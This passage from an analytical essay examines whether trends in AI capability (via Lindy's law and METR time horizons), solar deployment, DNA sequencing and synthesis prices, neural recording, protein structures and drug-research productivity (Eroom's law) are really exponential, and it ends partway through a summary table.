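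Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his article appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% ranges. But those ranges were very wide. For a play that had run for a year, he predicted a closing between nine days and 39 years later. Ord adds that a rule can give the right odds and still make poor forecasts. If everyone guessed each year that they had as many years left as they had already lived, half of the guesses would be too high and half too low, but a five-year-old would expect to die at ten.

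AI is not a complete mystery in Caves's sense, because data centres take a known time to build and AI companies' spending can double only so many times before it is limited by the size of the economy. Alexander agrees that forecasts should rely on such knowledge first, and offers Lindy's law to people who distrust those forecasts.

### When did the trend begin?

A forecast based on Lindy's law depends heavily on the starting date the forecaster picks. In another essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the landmark discoveries that led to today's AI models. The table gives forecasts starting from four of those discoveries and from his own date of 2019.

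| Start of the clock | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 33% |
| The first reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 55% |

If we count from OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, the chance had fallen to just under half by October 2026, only because another five months had passed.

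Alexander writes that the median wait before a trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. METR's time horizons began growing faster at some point in 2024, so by his own rule that time should be counted from then, and the 22% figure is much too low.

However, the trend could change by speeding up. It did so in 2024, and Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of the next change. The 55% is therefore the chance of a change in either direction within two years, not the chance that AI's progress flattens in that time.

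### The burden of proof

Alexander uses Lindy's law to argue about the burden of proof. He says people who claim that AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of AI progress, including obvious inputs such as the growth of data centres, or explain why they don't start from Lindy's law.

The best reply comes from the LessWrong discussion, where *all exponentials are eventually s curves* argues that anyone who thinks growth is far from its ceiling should also offer a theory of why, instead of using an exponential because nothing better is available. Lindy's law doesn't supply that theory. Suppose the alarming level is ten doublings away and each takes four months, so the trend has to last another 3.3 years. Counting the trend's age from 2019, Lindy's law gives it a 68% chance of lasting that long. Counting from September 2024, the chance is 33%. Neither figure justifies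 saying that AI will reach that level or that it never will.

The burden of proof therefore seems to fall on whoever makes the more definite claim. Alexander is right that "never" is a very definite claim, and "all exponentials end" does not justify it. But a sceptic who only doubts that the trend will last another three years claims much less, and can reasonably ask for evidence that it will.

One commenter in the same discussion has bet the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo $250 that the length of tasks AI can do will grow more slowly than exponentially. He says he has a long list of concrete reasons and did not reach this view by fitting a sigmoid. Alexander asks for this kind of case, and the bet also gives both sides a financial stake in being right.

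### Solar power

Forecasters have been wrong about solar power in both directions. Alexander cites a chart comparing the forecasts in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* with actual installations. Edition after edition showed yearly installations levelling off, but they kept growing.

Simple extrapolation also did badly. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that extending the growth of solar energy would bring it to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2025 solar panels generated about 9% of the world's electricity, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). One more doubling of that share would exceed the agency's figure for 2050. But electricity is only part of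 energy consumption, so the extrapolation for 2027 was far too high.

Rob Carlson, who drew the Carlson curves for DNA, calculates how much the assumed ceiling matters in Planetary Technologies' *How Fast Is The Energy Transition Going?* (2025). He compares logistic curves for the world's total solar panel capacity, with ceilings from 10 to 100 terawatts (TW). Capacity at the end of 2024 was about 15% of the lowest ceiling, or 1.5% of the highest. The data up to then were too variable to show which curve capacity was following.

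On a logistic curve, a quantity at 15% of its ceiling is 2.5 early doubling times from the inflection point, and a quantity at 1.5% is about 6 away. Total capacity tripled in the four years to early 2026, so it doubled about every 2.5 years. With that doubling time, the inflection point would be roughly 6 years away with the low ceiling and 15 with the high one. In Carlson's scenarios, yearly installations peak in 2030 with the low ceiling and in 2040 with the high one, so making the ceiling ten times higher delays the peak by only a decade. The peak is also about ten times higher, at 6 TW a year instead of 0.62.

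Carlson thought solar was so cheap that a slowdown would be more surprising than growth beyond expectations. He also pointed out that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, had wrongly predicted a sudden slowdown for several years in a row. A slowdown came soon afterwards, and it was worse than BloombergNEF had expected. Early in 2025 the firm forecast that the world would install 753 gigawatts (GW) in 2026. By October 2026 it had cut that forecast to 584 GW, 10.8% less than in 2025, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). RenewEconomy's figures for earlier years contradict Alexander's remark that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

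Most of the decline is in China, which installed 71.8 GW in the first half of 2026, down from 212.2 GW a year earlier. BloombergNEF analyst Jenny Chase attributes this mainly to a nearly saturated market, according to DonanımHaber's *BloombergNEF, 2026'da güneş enerjisi kurulumlarının düşmesini bekliyor* (2026). But the comparison exaggerates the fall, because a change in China's pricing policy caused a rush of installations in 2025, with 92 GW in May alone, as pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025) reported. In pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026), GlobalData's analysts blame policy changes in a few large markets rather than weakness in solar itself.

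The low ceilings become more likely if Chase is right, but 2026 may be only a pause if GlobalData is right. Either way, total capacity is still growing. At 584 GW a year, it would go from 3 TW to 10 TW in 12 years, so Carlson's lowest ceiling would hold only if annual installations kept falling.

### A 24-hour forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast the best AI model's time horizon at the end of the year. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours on software tasks. The growth rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because growth might recently have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

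A month later she wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her 24-hour forecast already looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The forecast would be right only if the horizon doubled just once more in over ten months, but even on the long-run trend it doubled nearly twice a year. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

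Her original forecast was too close to the long-run trend. Starting from five hours in mid-January, the horizon would reach about 17 hours by the end of December at METR's doubling time since 2019, or about 75 hours at its doubling time since 2024. METR published the faster figure only after she made the forecast, but it is far outside the range she had given a 60% chance. The choice between the two rates mattered more than anything else in the forecast.

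The revision also relies heavily on one noisy measurement. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was near the bottom of its 95% interval, at 5.3 hours, growth at the long-run rate would bring it to only about 17 hours by December, and the first forecast might have been fine. Starting from the latest point, as Farmer and Lafond do with costs, is sensible when shocks are permanent, but measurement error isn't, so a forecaster should give some weight to the earlier models as well. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and had other evidence. The model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours.

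Cotra also suspects that long tasks are less of an obstacle than they look. Most software projects that take many months consist of smaller pieces, and an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete a project of any size by dividing it up. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it works even fairly well, time horizons could soon grow faster than exponentially when measured by the hours a task would take one person working alone. A colleague of hers suggests instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which grows much less for projects that many people can share.

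METR may never be able to determine which forecast was closer, because its current tasks are too short and Cotra expected her colleagues to struggle to build longer ones in time.

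## DNA sequencing and synthesis

The best-known exponential trends in biotechnology are the falling costs of reading and writing DNA. A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. Two strands usually wind around each other with their bases paired, so biologists measure length in bases or base pairs. Sequencing means reading the order of the bases. Most machines read only short pieces, so laboratories read vast numbers of overlapping pieces and use a computer to fit them together. Synthesis means building DNA with its bases in a chosen order. The standard chemistry adds one base at a time and works best for short single strands, known as oligonucleotides or oligos. Manufacturers join many oligos to make a gene, which is typically about a thousand base pairs long.

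### Carlson's claim

Rob Carlson started collecting data in the summer of 2000 for an essay competition about the world in 2050. He had to telephone people for rough estimates of their time and effort, and search journals and technical notes for data on machine performance. His 2003 paper, *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies*, compared the number of bases one person could read or write in a day with the number of transistors on a chip. After a sceptical review, the published version referred more cautiously to the "appearance" of exponential progress.

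The caution was justified for reading DNA. The table he later posted has only four figures for reading productivity from before 2003: 25,600 bases per person per day in 1986, 62,400 in 1994, 422,000 in 1997 and 576,000 in 1999. Productivity doubled about every six years up to 1994 and every 19 months after that. The figures for writing DNA are closer to a constant rate. They rose from 200 in 1990 to 15,320 in 1997 and 138,000 in 2000, doubling every 13 months and then every 11. That is more than nine doublings, but it rests on three rough estimates.

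In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, Carlson (2005) wrote that he was not proposing a Moore's law for biology. The pace of chipmaking depends on long-term plans for factories that cost billions of dollars, whereas biology is cheap, so he guessed that his curves were a lower limit on future gains in productivity. For several years he was right about reading DNA, where productivity rose from 10 million bases per person per day in 2006 to 54 billion in 2012, doubling roughly every six months.

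### The cost of reading a genome

Carlson has stopped tracking sequencing costs and recommends data from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which recorded costs from 2001 to 2022 at the sequencing centres it funded. His table has a thousandfold drop in 2015 that does not appear in NHGRI's data. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the figures and explains how NHGRI collected them.

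| Period | Cost per human genome | Halvings | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 3.7 | 20 months |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.15 million to $7,743 | 9.9 | 4.9 months |
| October 2011 – April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 0.9 | 4 years |
| April 2015 – July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | 1.6 | a single step |
| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 1.4 | 5 years |

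The last figure comes from Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, because Wetterstrand and LoTempio's printed table repeats two 2015 values under 2016 dates and seems misaligned after that. Two of the dividing dates match equipment changes. NHGRI's figures switch to a new generation of machines in January 2008, and the manufacturer Illumina introduced a much larger system in 2015.

The cost halved every 14 months on average over the 21 years, but it did not fall at that rate in any of the five periods. A straight line from the first point to the last would put the cost far too low in 2007 and far too high in 2011.

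The rate also changed within the first two periods. From 2001 to late 2004 the cost halved every 16 months, then every 26 months for the next three years. After the new machines arrived, it halved every 3.6 months for two years and then every 7.5 months for two more. Within each generation of machines, the cost fell quickly at first and then more slowly, much like one logistic curve following another.

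The early part of the burst was easy to mistake for a lasting trend. In 2010 Physics Today reported that the cost of sequencing seemed to be falling by an order of magnitude a year. This described the recent past fairly, since the cost per genome had fallen about 100-fold in the two years to October 2009, but over the next year it fell only 2.4-fold. If it had fallen tenfold a year from October 2010, a genome would have cost 29 cents by October 2015 instead of $1,245.

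The halving time of sequencing costs since 2015 depends heavily on the starting point. It is 5 years measured from July 2015, but 28 months measured from April, because the earlier start includes the sudden drop between those months. The decline after July was also uneven. The cost of reading a million bases stayed near 1.5 cents until late 2018, fell by roughly half during 2019, and was about 0.6 cents by 2021. These figures fit both a slow exponential with a five-year halving time and a single step down, and 1.4 halvings are too few to distinguish between them.

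The full series is therefore not strictly exponential. The decline was fairly fast but already slowing, then sped up sharply for four years, and then became much slower apart from one large drop.

### What NHGRI counted

Few of the costs in the chart came from sequencing actual human genomes. NHGRI estimated the cost of a genome by multiplying the cost of reading a million bases by 3,000, the approximate size of the human genome in millions of base pairs, and by the coverage, the average number of times the machines read each base. For years the centres mostly sequenced other species, including the chimpanzee, chicken and honeybee. Human projects did not make up most of their output until 2009.

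The estimate also depends on the assumed coverage. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for the older machines, which read pieces of 500 to 600 bases. The new machines read mostly pieces of 75 to 150 bases, which are harder to fit together, so NHGRI assumed 30-fold coverage from April 2008. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of reading a million bases fell about 4,600-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only 920-fold, because each genome now required five times as much reading. On average, the cost per million bases halved every 3.9 months and the cost per genome every 4.9 months. The burst is clear on both measures, but comparisons with other technologies need to specify which one is used.

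NHGRI's cost estimates include labour, supplies, overheads and the cost of machines spread over three years. They leave out most of the later data analysis, such as assembling the pieces and interpreting the results. The actual cost of a project could be much higher than the estimate for a single quarter. In October 2005 the estimate for a genome of human size was $13.8 million, but the dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, cost about $30 million because the work was done over a period when prices were higher.

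Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the thousand-dollar genome is really a thousand-dollar alignment. The sequencing machines read short pieces of DNA, which a computer matches to a reference genome that earlier researchers assembled at great expense. Machines that read much longer pieces cost more to use, but they make it easier to assemble a new genome without a reference. A chart of cost per genome doesn't distinguish between an aligned genome and a newly assembled one, so it doesn't show improvements in quality.

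### Why the fall slowed

Sequencing costs halved every few months because laboratories changed machines. They could make that change only once, which explains why the rapid fall ended, but not why costs fell so little between 2011 and 2015.

Carlson blames the slower fall in sequencing costs on a lack of competition. In early 2013 he thought the apparent slowdown might not mean much, but he soon changed his mind. *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* told readers to "politely refer" to the data anyone who claimed that costs were falling exponentially. Illumina's machines produced so much of the world's sequence data that the company effectively set prices for the industry. Competition still pushed it to improve performance, but it had no reason to pass the savings on to customers. Carlson expected no substantial fall in price until a serious rival threatened Illumina's market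 share. He also renamed his measure from "cost" to "price", a distinction that had hardly mattered when costs sometimes changed tenfold in a year but mattered much more once change slowed.

NHGRI's records support the first part of this argument. Illumina soon dominated production at the centres, and at the start of 2013 NHGRI dropped its reporting categories for two rival kinds of machine. The cost per genome fell by less than half over the three and a half years to April 2015.

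The next drop, a threefold fall in cost in one quarter of 2015, fits less well because it came from Illumina's own HiSeq X Ten system rather than a rival's machine. The system's chemistry was largely unchanged, but laboratories ran many machines in parallel. Carlson had allowed for this possibility, since Illumina had already advertised that the system could sequence a human genome for $1,000. A dominant company may therefore still cut prices sharply, perhaps because it expects to sell much more.

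A better test of Carlson's explanation would compare Illumina's prices with its production costs. If its costs kept falling while its prices stayed flat, weak competition was the main reason for the slowdown. If its costs also levelled off, the main reason was the technology. NHGRI's data can't be used for this test because they show only what the centres spent.

Slower growth in output may also have contributed, as Wright's law would predict. The centres' cumulative output doubled almost ten times between October 2007 and October 2011, but only three times between July 2015 and May 2022.

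### Sequencing since 2022

NHGRI's chart of DNA sequencing costs, the most famous chart in biotechnology, has not been extended past 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio think another single curve is unlikely to replace it, because laboratories now use several kinds of machine for different purposes, and far more groups do sequencing than the few large centres whose costs NHGRI tracked.

Companies' claims suggest that prices have kept falling. Komadina reports that Illumina reached $200 a genome in 2023, and the full title of Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) refers to a "Sub-$100 Genome". *Sequencing Costs* (2025), a guide for planning experiments, gives about $3 per billion bases as an achievable price on most state-of-the-art machines in August 2025. At that price, sequencing a human genome at 30-fold coverage, which requires about 90 billion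 bases, would cost about $270 before sample preparation.

These figures may not be comparable with NHGRI's series, because they may cover different costs. NHGRI warns that researchers, institutions and companies usually account for sequencing costs in different ways, and a manufacturer's headline price need not include the labour and overheads that NHGRI counted. Combining the two sources would give a fall from $525 in 2022 to $100 in 2024, a halving time of about a year, and would make the fast exponential seem to have returned. It is fairer to compare Illumina's claims with each other. They fell from $1,000 in 2015 to $200 in 2023, a halving time of about three and a half years. That is somewhat faster than NHGRI's series after its 2015 drop, but much slower than the burst.

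*DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (Carlson, 2025) bases its latest sequencing figures on the UG 100, a machine from Ultima, a newer manufacturer. The machine can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year at 30-fold coverage, or roughly 7.4 trillion bases a day, and starting a run takes only about an hour of human work. If each machine needed one full-time operator, productivity per person would have doubled about every 22 months since 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law. One person could probably run several machines, in which case productivity grew faster.

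Ultima's arrival may also help to test Carlson's argument about competition. Prices appear to have fallen further when Illumina's rivals improved, as he predicted, but those rivals also introduced new machines. Advertised prices can't show how much of the fall came from better technology and how much from lower profit margins.

### The price of writing DNA

Carlson's list is still the main long series of synthesis prices. He compiled it from price surveys and conversations with people in the industry. The table gives prices for selected years, in dollars per base. The oligo prices are for the traditional method, which makes relatively large amounts of each oligo in a separate column.

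| Year | Short oligos | Genes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 1.00 | – |
| 1999 | – | 25.00 |
| 2000 | 0.30 | – |
| 2003 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2006 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2007 | – | 0.50 |
| 2010 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 2014 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2017 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The price of oligos halved about every four years from 1992 to 2006. The rate was fairly steady, so this looks like a slow exponential, although it covers only 3.3 halvings. Over the next 11 years the price halved just once.

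Gene prices fell much faster. From 1999 to 2007 they halved every 17 months, and the rate was almost constant, with a halving time of 18 months in the first half of the period and 16 in the second. This span of 5.6 halvings is the best example of a constant percentage rate in any of the DNA price series, although it rests on only a few approximate prices. The decline then slowed abruptly, to a halving time of four years from 2007 to 2014.

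The two price series help to explain why. A gene's price has to cover the oligos it contains and the work of joining them. In 2003 a base in a finished gene cost 27 times as much as a base in an oligo, so manufacturers could make genes much cheaper by assembling them more efficiently. By 2014 it cost only 2.5 times as much, so they could cut the price little further unless oligos became cheaper too. Oligos were not getting much cheaper, because the industry relied on decades-old chemistry. Carlson noted that the price of an oligo by then usually depended more on labour, rent and insurance than on the chemicals.

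Newer methods have largely removed this limit by making many different oligos at once, in very small amounts, on arrays. Carlson quotes claims that array oligos cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base, though he finds reliable data hard to get. Even at $0.001 per base, the oligos for both strands would cost $0.002 per base pair, or about 3% of the lowest current gene prices. If those claims are right, oligos account for only a small part of the price of a gene today.

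### Gene prices from 2014 to 2026

Prices for genes differ so much that almost any halving time can be calculated from them. In *On DNA and Transistors*, Carlson wrote around 2016 that they were falling by 15% every three or four years, or about 5% a year, a rate that halves a price in 13.5 years. But in his table, gene prices fell by about 19% a year between 2010 and 2014, and then fivefold in the two years to 2016.

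The same post gives an average price of $0.34 per base pair, which GenScript, one of the largest manufacturers, reported receiving in 2014. Carlson thought this was much too high. He suspected that GenScript had counted the two strands separately, so the figure comparable with his own would be $0.17.

BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) reports that list prices on four suppliers' websites in August 2026 were $0.07 per base pair at Twist Bioscience, $0.08 at Quintara Biosciences, and $0.15 at both Bio Basic and GenScript. Another manufacturer, Elegen, cut its lowest list price to $0.07 in January. The table shows how much the choice of prices matters.

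| Earlier price | 2026 price | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenScript's average in 2014, $0.34 | Lowest list price, $0.07 | 5.3 years |
| GenScript's average in 2014, $0.34 | GenScript's list price, $0.15 | 10 years |
| The same average, as corrected by Carlson, $0.17 | Lowest list price, $0.07 | 9 years |
| Carlson's gene price for 2014, $0.15 | Lowest list price, $0.07 | 11 years |
| Gen9's price in 2013, about $0.07 | Lowest list price, $0.07 | No fall |

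The first row compares an average price with a minimum price, which makes progress look faster than in the other rows. GenScript's average covered all the genes it sold, including long and difficult ones, while a lowest list price applies to the simplest orders. BioBricks notes that the final quote depends on the gene's length, its complexity and the delivery time. Some of the apparent fall from $0.34 to $0.07 is therefore the difference in price between typical and easy orders, which already existed in 2014.

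The second row at least uses the same company, though it still compares an average with an advertised starting price. The last row compares two low advertised prices, but Carlson knew of nobody outside universities who paid as little as Gen9's. The real rate is probably a halving every ten years or so, but none of the comparisons is good enough to be sure, or to show whether the rate was steady. (None of these prices allows for inflation, so the real fall was somewhat faster.)

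Carlson's figure of $0.02 for 2017 is lower than every list price in 2026. Prices may have risen since then, as McCarty reports that they have been flat or rising since 2020. The $0.02 could also be a privately negotiated price for very large orders, or it may have been too low to last. Carlson reports that manufacturers have often sold DNA at a loss, and that most companies that once offered synthesis have gone bankrupt or merged into other businesses. A fall in price may therefore reflect a supplier's losses rather than better technology, and prices may rise when that supplier closes.

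The price per base pair also doesn't reflect changes in the product. Elegen's price of $0.07 is for DNA up to 7,000 base pairs long. The company says its customers now get DNA copied from a single molecule for the price of less uniform fragments. If that is right, a customer in 2026 gets more for $0.07 than Gen9's customers did.

### A small market and missing data

The economics of synthetic DNA also make a long, fast fall in price less likely than it was for chips. Each new generation of electronic device contains more transistors, so chipmakers could cut the price of a transistor every year and still earn more. Carlson argues that a company that makes a drug or a chemical with engineered microbes needs only one correct copy of the DNA, because the microbes copy it as they multiply. Developing the product may require many test versions, but once it works, the company has no reason to order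 that DNA again.

The market has stayed small as a result. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated that customers worldwide spent $137 million on synthetic genes and $241 million on oligos in 2014. Carlson had previously estimated $350 million for genes and about $700 million for oligos. He calculated that the industry had shipped only about a million genes in 2014.

Frost & Sullivan expected the market for genes to grow by 14.7% a year until 2019. With prices falling by 5% a year, the number of base pairs sold would have to grow by about 20% a year to meet that forecast, and Carlson could think of few customers whose orders were growing that fast. Lower prices might not attract many more orders, because DNA is a small part of the cost of developing a product and customers also care about delivery times, which could be weeks or months. Carlson thinks demand might grow much faster if companies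 began to store computer data in DNA, because they would need new DNA for every file.

Carlson's productivity figures for DNA synthesis end in 2007, at 2.5 million bases per person per day. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had released a new synthesis machine with relevant performance figures since 2008. He thinks productivity must have risen substantially on the machines that companies build for themselves, but they do not publish the data. Any chart that extends the productivity curve beyond 2008 is therefore an extrapolation. Prices can't show whether productivity has risen, since a list price stuck at $0.07 could mean that the technology has stalled or that manufacturers are keeping the savings to stay in business.

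## Other trends in biotechnology

People who call biotechnology exponential usually point to DNA sequencing and synthesis, so those two can't show how common exponential trends are in the field. Estimating that requires a sample chosen without regard to how fast each quantity grew. A random sample would be best, but nobody seems to have a full list of biotechnology's trends to draw from, so the eight quantities below are a compromise. They cover laboratory methods, a scientific archive, the drug industry and the wider economy. Six have published figures spanning at least ten years, and the other two have a published growth rate but no clear starting date.

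Half of the sample concerns drugs, which probably makes progress in biotechnology look slower than it is, because new drugs must go through human trials. The sample leaves out the length of synthetic genomes and the yields of biological manufacturing because they lack a consistent data series. Either might have added a faster trend.

### Neurons recorded at once

Neuroscientists can record the activity of individual neurons by placing tiny electrodes next to them. In the 1950s they recorded from one or a few neurons at a time. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons they could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. According to *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026), the data came from 56 studies and fell roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic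 scale. The number doubled almost seven times, with a fitted doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years, or 9.8% growth a year.

Stevenson and Kording also forecast that, if the trend continued, researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. Musacchio judges that this has largely come true, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) likewise reports that progress continued at essentially the same pace and that recording about 1,000 cells is now almost routine.

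Published exponentials rarely pass a test on later data. This one did, but the test was easy. Fifteen years is only two doublings at the old rate, or a fourfold increase. A doubling time of 4.5 years would have given a tenfold increase, and "hundreds to thousands" fits either increase.

The shorter doubling time is a serious possibility. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) refitted the electrode data with a method that gives more weight to large counts, and therefore to recent records, and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. A curve that allowed growth to speed up fitted visibly better and put the current doubling time at 3.6 years. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions, although his laboratory's running tally, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven. As with the curves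 fitted to METR's time horizons, much of the disagreement comes from how much weight each method gives the newest points.

Microscopes can record far more neurons than electrodes can, by detecting light from cells as they become active. xcorr estimated a doubling time of slightly under two years for these optical methods, but warned that the estimate could change greatly as more data arrived. Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of rate. Going from 1,000 neurons to a million takes ten doublings, which is 74 years at the original rate for electrodes, 36 years at the fastest rate fitted to electrode data and 20 years at the optical rate. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* that recording every neuron in a mouse's brain was between two decades and a century away.

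Combining the two methods in one series would change what the series measures. Urai and colleagues note that optical recording gives up some precision in time, clarity of signal or depth in the brain. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* similarly warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things.

Much of the growth also came from advances in electronics. Modern electrodes depend on silicon manufacturing, and xcorr attributes the fast progress in optical methods to cheap light sensors developed for mobile phones and telecommunications. Brain tissue limits both methods, though, because more electrodes displace more tissue and scattered light makes deep cells hard to see.

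### Solved protein structures

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules, determined by experiment. According to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*, it opened in 1971 with seven structures. *Reformulation of the protein databank for real-time search of geometrical attributes* counts 238,089 on 20 June 2025. The archive grew by an average of 21% a year and doubled 15 times in 54 years, more doublings than any other series in the sample.

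Two endpoints can't show whether the rate was constant, and it has probably fallen. At 21% a year, the archive would have reached about 289,000 structures by June 2026. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* gives a later count of more than 260,000, though that count has no exact date and may include molecules that the earlier one left out. Percentage growth was also bound to look fast at first, because the archive started with seven structures and a few dozen more were enough to double it several times.

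### Eroom's law

The clearest long exponential trend in the sample is a decline in the productivity of drug research. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" in Moore's law backwards. In *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total fall from 1950 to 2010 at roughly a hundredfold, which is 6.6 halvings, or a fall of 7.4% a year.

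Figures for the years in between are rough but consistent with a steady rate. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* gives about ten drugs per billion dollars in the 1970s and fewer than one by 2000. If that tenfold fall took 25 years, the halving time was 7.5 years, and over the rest of the six decades it was about 10.5 years. The figures are too rough for this difference to be evidence that the rate changed.

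The number of new drugs hardly changed during those decades, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approving 20 to 30 a year until around 2010. Drugs per dollar fell because the industry's spending grew roughly a hundredfold, or about 8% a year. Eroom's law therefore mainly reflects exponential growth in spending. Chipmakers also kept adding researchers, but their extra effort improved chips by a constant percentage each year, while drug companies spent more to produce about the same number of drugs.

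The ratio is a crude measure. Scannell points out that an approval today differs from one in the 1960s, and that a few drugs are worth vastly more than the rest. The ratio counts a Covid vaccine that let billions of people return to normal life the same as a drug that barely improves on an old one.

The 2012 paper named four causes. In a recent interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell said he still considers them broadly right for the period from 1950 to 2010.

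- **Better than the Beatles.** A new drug has to improve on every good old one, as if a new band had to beat the Beatles while their records cost almost nothing. Copies of old drugs, known as generics, often cost about a tenth of the original price. They made up a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases that have resisted treatment for decades.
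- **The cautious regulator.** Regulators have tolerated less risk since 1962, when Congress tightened the law after the thalidomide disaster, and they rarely relax a requirement. Scannell would now rename this cause, because regulators reflect what society expects. Few people would want to go back to the way doctors experimented on patients in 1950.
- **Throw money at it.** Research used to earn such good returns that companies answered most problems with more money and staff. Scannell thinks this tendency has probably weakened since returns began falling around 2000.
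- **The basic research and brute force bias.** Companies overestimated how much molecular biology, and machines that test huge collections of compounds, would raise the odds that a drug works in people. This is the cause that Scannell has done most to develop since.

### Whether the decline stopped in 2010

Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per research dollar has "bumped around flat" since 2010. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, published in a biotechnology investor's newsletter called The Century of Biology, cites him for the opposite, saying he recently showed that the law has "steadily continued".

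A rough calculation supports the first version. If the ratio had kept halving every nine years, it would have fallen another 3.2-fold between 2010 and 2025. Approvals roughly doubled over that time, so research spending would have had to grow more than sixfold. If the ratio stayed flat, spending only doubled. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, and also found that efficiency had recently stabilised. It describes a lasting recovery as doubtful because too many drugs still fail in late trials.

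The number of drugs approved each year has risen since 2000. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* gives averages of 25 a year from 2000 to 2010, 34 from 2011 to 2017 and about 50 from 2018 to 2024, followed by 46 in 2025. But many of the new drugs are for small groups of patients. Of the 46 drugs approved in 2025, 25 had a special status for rare diseases (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. If output were measured by the number of patients who could benefit, rather than the number of drugs, Eroom's law might not have stopped at all.

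More hopeful writers see the start of a recovery. *The endless frontier?* points to rising approvals and to biological markers that help doctors match cancer drugs to patients. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* attributes much of the improvement to genetics. Scannell agrees in part. When a rare disease comes from a fault in one gene, researchers can often build a laboratory model that behaves much like the human disease. Common diseases with many causes have benefited much less.

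Costs have kept rising at the largest companies. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts their average cost of bringing a drug to market at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, a 2.2-fold rise (Deloitte describes it as nearly doubling). This growth of 5.5% a year doesn't necessarily contradict a flat ratio, because smaller companies produce many new drugs and inflation explains some of the increase.

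Returns on the same companies' research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. No curve fitted to the earlier returns would have predicted that one class of medicine would more than double the industry's apparent productivity.

The number of drugs in development, from early laboratory tests onwards, rose every year from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, then fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. Citeline, the firm that counts them, had changed how it collects data, which probably exaggerated the fall. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* quotes Citeline as saying that the total has really been "fairly flat over the past few years". If so, some of the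 last increases before 2026 may also have been artefacts.

### How many of the eight are exponential

The table also includes the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's estimate of biotechnology's economic impact. The rate for yearly approvals is based on the averages for 2000–2010 and 2018–2024.

| Quantity | Years | Doublings | Shape | Average yearly change | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
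| New US drugs per research dollar | 1950–2010 | 6.6 halvings | Exponential fall, then flat | −7.4% | Scannell |
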